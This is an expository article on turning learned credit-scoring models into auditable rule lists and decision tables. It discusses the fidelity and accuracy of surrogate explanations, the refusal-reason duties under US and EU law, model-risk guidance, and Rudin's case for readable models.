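# Extracting auditable business rules from learned models, and the limits of explaining a model after the fact

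## Decisions, rules and learned models: the terms needed

Banks, insurers and payment companies make the same few decisions thousands of times a day, such as whether to grant a loan, what to charge for a policy, or whether to hold a card payment that looks like fraud. For a long time they wrote their policies as rules, which a clerk or a program applied. Many now use learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from statistical fitting to past cases. When a customer, a regulator or an internal auditor asks for the reason behind a decision, a firm with written rules can point to the rule, but a firm with a learned model often has nothing to point to. It can try to turn the model into explicit rules, or it can keep the model and use a second procedure to explain its decisions afterwards. Neither idea is new. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces attempts to get rules out of neural networks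 (learned models built from layers of simple connected units) to the end of the 1980s. The terms have since become inconsistent, and a small loan example helps to define them.

### A loan decided by rules

The Object Management Group, or OMG, is a consortium that maintains the industry standard for writing business decisions down. It defines a decision as "the act of determining an output value" from a number of input values, by some logic that fixes how the one follows from the others. Take a lender whose output is "approve" or "refuse" and whose inputs are the applicant's missed payments over the past year, the share of monthly income that goes on repaying debt, and the time in the present job. All three are ordinary grounds for refusal in the United States: CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has a tick-box for each.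 The lender's policy runs:

1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. If debt repayments take more than 40 per cent of income, refuse.
3. If the applicant has held the present job for two years or more, approve.

In every other case, refuse.

Ana has missed no payments, spends 30 per cent of her income on debt and has been in her job for four years. Rules 1 and 2 do not match her but rule 3 does, so the lender approves. Ben missed one payment, spends 45 per cent of his income on debt and has been in his job for six years. Rule 1 does not match him but rule 2 does, so the lender refuses. Ben's six years would have satisfied rule 3, but the lender stopped at rule 2.

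This is a *rule list*, a sequence of if-then rules that the lender tries in order. The first rule that matches decides the case, and a default covers the rest. Here "default" means the closing line, "in every other case, refuse", not a borrower's failure to repay. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) calls the "if" part of a rule its antecedent and the "then" part its consequent, and describes a rule in a list as active only when the conditions of all the earlier rules have failed. Read on its own, rule 3 seems to guarantee a loan to anyone with two years in a job, but Ben meets that condition and is refused because rule 2 matches him first. If rules 2 and 3 were swapped, with their wording unchanged, the lender would approve him.

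A *rule set* has no fixed order. If the lender's three rules form a set, Ben matches two of them, one for refusal and one for approval, so the set also needs a stated way to settle conflicts. Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) settle them differently from task to task in *EVOTER*, a method that produces rules by simulated evolution: sometimes only the first matching rule acts, sometimes a coefficient attached to each action decides which one is taken, and sometimes every matching action is taken. Under the first setting, the "rule set" is in effect a rule list. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues for sets because a reader of a list must understand both the rules and the relations among them, while a reader of a set needs to understand only the rules. It also notes that most methods that claim to learn unordered sets impose an implicit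 order.

A *decision table* lays rules out in rows, with a column for each input and one for the outcome. Here is the lender's policy again, rewritten so that the order no longer matters:

| Row | Missed payments, past year | Debt repayments as share of income | Time in present job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or more | any | any | refuse |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | over 40% | any | refuse |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 40% or less | 2 years or more | approve |
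| 4 | 0 or 1 | 40% or less | under 2 years | refuse |

Ana matches only row 3, and Ben matches only row 2. The rows are longer, though, because each now includes the conditions that the order used to imply, and the default has become a row with its own conditions.

The standard for such tables is *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN), which dates from 2015 and reached version 1.6 in September 2026. It combines a diagram of how decisions depend on one another and on data with a language precise enough for a computer to run (OMG, *Decision Model and Notation*, 2026). Each table has a hit policy, which determines what happens when several rows match. Four of these policies return a single answer. Under "unique", at most one row may match any input; under "any", several may match if they agree; under "priority", the table returns the highest-ranked outcome among the matching rows; and under "first",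 it returns the outcome of the topmost matching row, which makes the table a rule list. Red Hat, which built these policies into its rule engine, describes first-hit tables as common but not good practice, because their meaning depends on the order of the rows.

The rows of a decision table may not satisfy the policy the table declares. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the notation with a four-row table that grades loans by income and loan size and is marked both unique and complete. But an applicant with an income of 800 who wants to borrow 700 matches two rows with different grades, and an applicant with an income of 1,800 matches none.

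DMN also does not guarantee that a person can read the logic. OMG notes that a decision model may call any analytic model that has the form of a function. A learned model has that form, so a single box in a DMN diagram can represent a model whose logic a person cannot read.

### The same loan decided by a learned model

Suppose the lender has records of 50,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's details and whether they repaid. A fitting procedure starts with an adjustable formula, then repeatedly compares its estimates with what happened and changes the formula's internal numbers to reduce the errors. The result is a function that takes an applicant's details and returns a score, which estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Ana's score is 4 per cent and Ben's is 14 per cent. The lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent, so it approves Ana's loan and refuses Ben's.

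Nobody wrote a rule about missed payments or debt. The 10 per cent cut-off is a rule of sorts, but it is the same for everyone and does not explain why Ben scored 14. The CFPB's sample letter to refused applicants describes credit scoring similarly, as a system that assigns numerical values to the items in an application, based on the repayment histories of large numbers of customers.

In 2025, European Central Bank supervisors held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees, and that none let a model keep learning after deployment. The function therefore stays fixed between releases, which helps auditors. The models mostly advise human staff, though the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) adds that small retail loans are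 sometimes approved automatically. The sample is small, and the banks were describing their own practices.

Tree-based models are a partial exception to the statement that a learned model contains no rules. A decision tree is a branching series of if-then tests, and a single small tree is as readable as the lender's list. But tree-based scoring models commonly add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, so no single test determines the result.

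A model like that is *opaque*, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output by reading it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the older term "black box" to two kinds of function, those too complicated for any human to comprehend and those their owners keep secret. Disclosure removes only the secrecy, so the lender in the example may have all of its model's code and still be unable to tell Ben what happened.

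A learned model can also be transparent. Computers can fit rule lists to data as they fit other models, and *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) cites methods for doing so from as early as 1989. Rudin gives the example of a three-rule list that predicts re-arrest using only age and the number of past crimes. It looks like a person's rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in criminal records.

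### Imitating the model: surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after training. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, give each input a share of the credit for Ben's 14 per cent. Other methods build a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the opaque one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the two models as teacher and pupil: the surrogate, which may be a small tree, a rule list or a short linear formula, learns from the complex model's answers, and a user can then reason with the surrogate directly.

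For the lender it might go like this. An analyst puts several thousand applications to the model, records "approve" or "refuse" for each, and searches for a short rule list that reproduces the answers. Say the search returns the same three rules and default as before. The analyst has then done *rule extraction*. (In industry "business rule extraction" often means a different job, recovering rules from old program code, as in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) and Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*.)

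How good are the extracted rules? There are two things to compare them with, the model and the world. Zhou writes $f_R(x)$ for the answer of the rules on case $x$, $f_N(x)$ for the answer of the network they came from, and $h(x)$ for the correct answer. Over a set of test cases,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

*Fidelity* is how often the rules agree with the model, and *accuracy* is how often they agree with what happened. The example of four past borrowers shows how much the two can differ. The lender granted all four loans under an earlier policy, so it knows whether each borrower repaid, which it could never find out for someone it refused.

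| Borrower's record | Model | Rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 20% of income on debt, 5 years in job | approve | approve | repaid |
| 3 missed payments, 30% on debt, 6 years in job | refuse | refuse | did not repay |
| No missed payments, 38% on debt, 3 years in job | approve | approve | did not repay |
| No missed payments, 25% on debt, 8 months in job | refuse | refuse | repaid |

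The rules match the model in every row, so their fidelity is 100 per cent. They are right about the borrower in the top two rows and wrong in the bottom two, so their accuracy is 50 per cent. The model's accuracy must also be 50 per cent, because rules with perfect fidelity make the same mistakes as the model.

If the analyst tightens rule 2 from 40 per cent to 35, the rules refuse the third borrower, who did not repay, and nothing else in the table changes. Accuracy rises and fidelity falls, both to 75 per cent. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Where the model is wrong, a rule can match the model's decision or the actual outcome, but not both.

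The gap also appears in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Against real costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the network 0.87, and a linear formula fitted directly to the costs 0.78. The direct formula could be expected to beat the surrogate because it was fitted to the costs themselves, but the difference is surprisingly large given how closely the surrogate matched the network. These numbers come from linear formulas on one modest dataset and do not carry over to rule lists, but the reason for the gap does, because an extracted rule list is also fitted to the model's answers.

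A fidelity figure also depends on the cases used to measure it. If the model approves 95 of every 100 applicants, the policy "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95 per cent but explains none of the refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that the usual remedy for such imbalanced data is to compute fidelity separately for each class of outcome.

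"Fidelity" and "surrogate" each have a second meaning that can reverse the sense of a sentence. The glossary of *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) defines fidelity in engineering simulation as closeness to the physical phenomenon, which is nearer to what accuracy means for the lender. Shahrzad and colleagues evolve rules "with a surrogate", meaning a model of the task itself on which they can try out candidate rules. *Outcome predictor* is a clearer name for such a model, because it estimates what an action would lead to and does not imitate another model.

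### Rules that explain and rules that decide

Once the analyst has extracted the rules, the lender can either keep making decisions with the model and present the rules as the explanation, or retire the model and make decisions with the rules.

Ben's case shows why it matters whether the model or the extracted rules make the decision. If the model decides, it refuses him at 14 per cent. The extracted rules also refuse him, by rule 2, so the lender writes that his debt repayments are too high. Ben pays off a credit card, which brings his repayments down to 39 per cent of income, and applies again. He now qualifies under the rules, but the model has no step at 40 per cent. His score falls only from 14 to 13 per cent, because most of it came from the missed payment, and the lender refuses him again. The rules matched the model's decision on his first application but gave the wrong reason for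 it.

This cannot happen when the rules make the decision. The lender refused Ben because of Rule 2. No other rule or score played a part, and at 39 per cent he would get the loan. A *faithful explanation* names the factors and logic that actually produced the output. Rules that make the decision always provide one, but rules that only accompany a model may not, and their fidelity score does not show whether they do. Rudin gives a more serious example from American re-arrest data, where age and criminal history correlate with race. A surrogate could reproduce a model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race even if the model never used race. Faithfulness also matters legally for a lender, because the CFPB's instructions require the reasons in a refusal letter to be the factors actually used.

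Rudin argues more generally from this that if an explanation matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. If the match is incomplete, some explanations are wrong, and a reader cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. The first claim holds for rules that give the model's answer on every possible input, even if they reach it by another route, but a perfect score on a few thousand test cases does not show that the rules do this. The second claim looks right, and Ben's letter is an example.

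Zhou (2004) distinguished rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand the network, from rule extraction *using* neural networks, which treats the network only as a tool for arriving at an accurate and readable system. Each purpose needs its own measure of success, but in practice studies have often pursued both. In *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2001) extracted rules from networks trained on credit risk and presented them as decision tables. They recommended the result both for helping experts explain the network's decisions and as a basis for building new credit-evaluation systems.

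A lender can also use rules for only some cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models in which rules decide the cases they apply to and an opaque model decides the rest. The share of cases that the rules decide is their *coverage*. The rest can also go to a person. OMG observes that such partial automation is more common than full automation, which requires logic that returns a result for every possible input. If the lender changed its last line from "refuse" to "refer to a loan officer", an officer would review the application from the borrower with eight months in the job, and the rules would no longer cover every case.

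## What an audit of an automated decision has to establish

Ben's refusal may come back to the lender in several ways. Ben can ask for the reason, a bank supervisor can ask how the lender knows that its scoring works, and a court can ask whether the letter Ben received described what really happened. An internal auditor has to prepare the firm for all of them. Their questions reduce to five demands:

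1. *Reproduce the decision.* From the stored application and the version of the logic in use that day, the firm can arrive at the same answer again.
2. *Name the reason that operated.* The reason in the letter is a factor that produced the refusal, not just a plausible one.
3. *Show behaviour across all customers.* The firm knows how often the logic is right, for whom it goes wrong, and whether either is changing.
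4. *Let the person contest the decision.* The applicant learns enough to object, and someone at the firm has the authority to reverse the outcome.
5. *Change the logic under control.* Every change has an owner, a test and a date.

No single law contains all five. They come from American credit law, European data protection law and bank supervisors' guidance on models. Much of this changed in 2025 and 2026, so older summaries are often out of date.

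### Naming the reason that operated

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the American statute against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. A lender that refuses a complete consumer application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to be the principal ones. It sets no number, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

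The regulation requires little detail. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Ben's letter could mention his debt repayments and leave out the 40 per cent limit. The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may list only factors that the system scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of the applicant's car (the commentary's example). Nor may a lender tick the nearest reason on a standard form if the actual reason was different. In the CFPB's example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient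 credit references".

When a rule refuses an applicant outright, the lender must disclose the specific condition that triggered the refusal, which the CFPB calls an automatic-denial factor. When a lender combines a score with a loan officer's review and refuses an applicant because of the score, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes the score and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses, the reasons must come from both. A lender that decides some cases by rule and the rest by model or staff therefore has to record which of them decided each case.

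For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons, and both assume that each factor earns its own points. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose Ben gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for debt. Applicants who only just passed average 26 and 20, so his largest shortfall is in debt (10 points, compared with 6 for payment history). All applicants average 34 and 22, so his largest shortfall is in payment history (14 points, compared with 12 for debt). Regulation B allows either answer, so even in a simple points system the main reason depends partly on which group the lender compares him with. A model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees has no separate points for each factor, so the lender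 must first divide the score among the inputs by some other method, such as feature attribution, which may not recover the true reason.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender's duty to give reasons still applies when its model is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave three grounds: it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

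The CFPB notice did not remove lenders' duties on refusal notices, which sit in the statute, the regulation and the commentary. The bureau asserted that its guidance had "in many instances" departed from the statute, but it offered no argument against either of the circulars that interpreted those duties. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy organisation, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says in its summary of the notice that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents. A lender that sends vague letters because its model is complicated is still taking a legal risk. The federal bureau is now less active, although the CFPB pointed out that state attorneys general and other federal agencies have overlapping powers.

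### Letting the person contest the decision

European law regulates automated decisions whether or not they concern credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These provisions apply whether or not the logic is opaque, so if a computer applied the lender's three rules with no human involved, Article 22 would cover the decision just as it would cover one made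 by a neural network.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Many lenders had assumed that they were outside Article 22 because a person signed off the final decision, and the ruling reduced the number of cases in which this is true. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

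The Court was also concerned that if the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could get no explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. This part of the reasoning is weaker for a bank that runs its own model. Still, a bank whose model only advises staff, as was usual in the ECB's workshops, should now check how often staff depart from the advice. If they almost never do, their signature may be weak evidence that a person made the decision.

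A second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked about the logic, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court's appointed expert thought the company should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

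The CJEU instead held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either to object. The company must give an explanation even if the processing is complex. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the score it had shown her differed from the one that had led to the refusal of her contract.

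This is more than Regulation B requires. An American lender need only tell Ben that his debt repayments counted against him, whereas a European lender might have to tell him what change would have got him the loan. The lender can work this out without a readable model by running Ben's application again with no missed payment, or with a lower debt figure, and checking whether the score drops below 10 per cent. But the answer has to be true of the logic used to make the decision. Advice based on the extracted rules, which misled Ben when he reapplied, would not describe the procedure "actually applied".

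A firm cannot cite trade secrecy to refuse outright to explain a decision. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the customer sees. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An auditor therefore needs to prepare two accounts, a short one for the customer and a full one that an authority could examine.

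The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026), a person can ask the firm that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions taken *on the basis of* a system's output, so it still applies when a human makes the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is likely to add to the GDPR mainly in cases where a person actually weighed the model's advice. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing trade association Leaseurope, confirms that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk.

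It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but days earlier an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed much of the high-risk regime. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and lasts until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August. But section 1 of Chapter III classifies systems as high-risk, and until it applies there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A careful lender would plan for the August 2026 date, particularly as the GDPR already requires it to explain fully automated decisions.

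### Showing how the logic behaves across all customers

A true reason for one refusal does not show that the lender is refusing the right people. Checking that is mainly the job of bank supervisors. For 15 years the standard American reference was a letter known as SR 11-7, which many descriptions of model governance still cite. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

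The new guidance divides validation into two main parts and adds continuing monitoring. *Conceptual soundness* covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by testing a default score against later repayments. Monitoring repeats such checks as customers, products and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Interpretability is only an option. Where a review of the theory is impractical, a bank may find interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, more useful. A bank could validate an opaque model under this guidance if its results proved accurate.

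The guidance is also weaker than readers who know its predecessor's reputation might expect. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They excluded generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced a coming request for information on banks' use of such systems and rescinded the office's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

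The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. They exclude deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind "their design or use". A policy that a credit committee wrote from experience is probably outside the guidance, but a rule list extracted from a learned model is harder to classify. It is simple and returns "approve" or "refuse" rather than an estimate, which favours excluding it, but its thresholds came from statistical fitting. A bank would be rash to treat extraction as a way to avoid validation, since the rules can reproduce the model's mistakes.

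Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions has taken a broader approach in Guideline E-23, which it published in final form in September 2025 and which takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. The guideline's definition of a model includes applications of judgement as well as statistical and machine-learning methods, so a Canadian bank would find it harder to argue that an extracted rule list is not a model. Like the American agencies, the office scales its expectations to each model's risk.

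Behaviour across customers also includes effects on particular groups. A neutral-looking rule, such as requiring two years in the present job, may exclude women or members of one ethnic group far more often than others. American lawyers call this disparate impact. Regulation B used to recognise it through an "effects test", but *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, reports that the bureau removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026. The other changes it lists concern discouraging people from applying and special-purpose credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. Mortgage lenders, and any lender in a state with its own disparate-impact law, therefore still need figures for each group.

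### Reproducing decisions and controlling changes

None of these texts explicitly requires a firm to rerun old decisions, but their other requirements imply it. A firm that cannot reproduce Ben's 14 per cent cannot show which factors led to it or test an explanation of it. The Austrian phone customer held one score while the operator had acted on another, and the dispute over the difference lasted for years. European law also puts the burden of proof on the firm. The CJEU restated in SCHUFA that whoever controls the processing of personal data must be able to show that the processing complies with the GDPR's principles.

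The Federal Reserve guidance is the most specific of the texts in force about changes to a model. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is too urgent for that, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Extending a model to a new purpose calls for new analysis. The agencies describe keeping an inventory of models as common practice and recommend documentation that tracks recommendations, responses and exceptions. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even though a vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The bank may then be unable to rerun a score from last year unless the vendor has kept that version of the model.

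Rules are easier to store than models, but they need to be stored just as carefully. Ben's refusal depended on rule 2 coming before rule 3, so an archive that kept the rules but not their order could not reproduce it.

### Whether any of this requires a readable model

None of the texts requires a model that a person can follow from input to output.

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Reasons for the individual | Validation across cases | Readable model |
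|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and its commentary | in force | yes | no general duty | no |
| CFPB circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | no longer in effect | yes, while they stood | no | no |
| SR 26-2 | current, but not enforceable | no | yes | no |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | in force | yes | only in general terms | no |
| AI Act, Article 86 | start date unclear | yes | no | no |
| Canada's E-23 | from 1 May 2027 | no | yes | no |

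Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to such a requirement. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the firms using them to interpret the output, which is much less than following how the model reached it. The EU has postponed this part of the Act to December 2027.

Some supervisors doubt that a stricter rule would be wise. In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations*, a paper on how regulators might deal with AI models that are hard to explain. The paper says that the available explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, but it still proposes that regulators accept some loss of explainability in return for better performance, provided that firms assess the risks and add safeguards. This trade-off is reasonable for validation, where good results can partly make up for a poor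 understanding of the model. But it does not work for refusal letters, because a model's better average performance does not help a lender tell Ben truthfully why it turned him down.

A firm that makes decisions with a readable rule list can easily meet several of the demands, because it can rerun the rules, identify the one that matched and compare two versions line by line. Readability helps much less with the third demand. Three short rules can misjudge borrowers as badly as an opaque model, or disadvantage one group as much, and the firm will learn this only by comparing decisions with outcomes.

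## Testing whether an opaque model is needed

A lender can also use loan outcomes to test whether it needs an opaque model. Before extracting rules from one, an analyst can fit a readable model, such as a short rule list, directly to the repayment records. The analyst then measures how much worse it predicts repayment than the best opaque model, using loans that neither was trained on. If the gap is negligible, the lender can make its decisions with the readable model and needs no after-the-fact explanation. Rudin complains that many researchers never try this because they assume the readable model will perform worse.

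### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin argues against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, partly because explanations of them can be false and partly because she believes the choice of algorithm makes little difference to accuracy when data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. She claims that if such data are properly prepared, neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it) do about as well as logistic regression or a rule list.

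COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 inputs, yet the three-rule CORELS list matches its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is some evidence that an opaque model is unnecessary, but it does not show that a short list can match the best learned model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin also cites more direct evidence from studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. Having so many inputs also makes COMPAS prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error.

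In Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. A benchmark on a fixed dataset cannot measure this benefit.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good readable model exists. A weaker proposal would make firms report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, so that the difference in accuracy is public.

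But the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is sometimes large. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* says that readable models should come first where possible, but that single decision trees are "rarely competitive for complex prediction tasks". In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from an American social survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 columns. A tree with four rules reached an R² of 0.28 on new cases, while 500 boosted trees reached 0.55. The boosted model had 32,000 rules, far too many to read.

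A four-rule tree is a weak baseline, and a larger tree or an additive model might have done better. Liu and colleagues then picked ten rules from the boosted model, shortened many of them and gave each a weight, and the weighted sum reached 0.50. So there was a readable model nearly as good as the opaque one, and they used the opaque one to help find it. They fitted the weights to real incomes rather than to the boosted model's predictions, so the ten rules did not have to reproduce its errors.

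### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin's explanation for the small gaps starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. The *Rashomon set* makes the idea exact. If $F$ is a family of models, $\hat L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest error, the set is

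$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

The set of good models contains every model whose error is within $\theta$ of the lowest error. If $\theta = 0.01$ and the lowest error is 28 per cent, the set contains every model that errs on at most 29 per cent of cases. A search of small decision trees on one set of re-arrest data found 1,365 good ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that a large set probably contains a simple model, as long as every complicated model has a simple one close to it.

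*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large sets to noise, meaning the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. The set would be large for loans because repayment is noisy. Whether Ana repays depends partly on whether she loses her job next year, which her application does not show.

They first prove that noise makes a model's measured error more variable. The simplest case needs only a line of algebra. Suppose a model errs on a share $e$ of cases, with $e$ below one half, and chance flips each outcome with probability $\rho$. Its error rate becomes

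$$e' = e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho = e+\rho(1-2e),$$

which is closer to one half. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is $e'(1-e')$, which is greatest at one half, so it rises. With an error rate of 20 per cent and 10 per cent of outcomes flipped, the error becomes 26 per cent and the variance goes from 0.160 to 0.192.

Higher variance makes training results a worse guide to new cases. For a finite family of models, Semenova and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error $L(f)$ of every good model satisfies

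$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $|R|$ is the number of models whose true error is near the best, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them. An analyst who sees a model do well in training and badly in validation will usually switch to a simpler family. In tests on four datasets, as the noise grew, cross-validation (repeated training on one part of the data and checking on another) chose shallower trees.

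The last step is that a larger share of the models in the simpler family are good. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under stated assumptions and confirm it computationally on 19 datasets. In a separate experiment on 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes and counted the good trees of a fixed depth. On average, the number of good trees rose as they flipped more outcomes.

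The argument gives a lender good reason to try a simple model, but it does not guarantee that the best simple model will perform as well as the best complicated one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their formula also has $n$ in the denominator, so noise hurts less as the data grow. A bank with five million past loans may be able to use a complicated pattern that it could not distinguish from chance with only ten thousand.

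### Fitting trees, rule lists and additive models

Many of today's methods for readable models search for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size}.$$

Size means the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree, and $\lambda$ is the accuracy that the analyst will give up to remove one rule or leaf. With $\lambda = 0.002$, a 7-leaf tree that errs on 28 per cent of cases scores 0.294, and a 20-leaf tree that errs on 27 per cent scores 0.310. The smaller tree is better on this measure because its score is lower.

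Older methods such as CART, from 1984, pick the best first split, then the best split after it, and never go back, so they can miss the best whole tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that several studies found that searching for the best whole tree improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. An accuracy gap between CART and a modern boosted model may therefore reflect an outdated algorithm as much as a limit on readable models.

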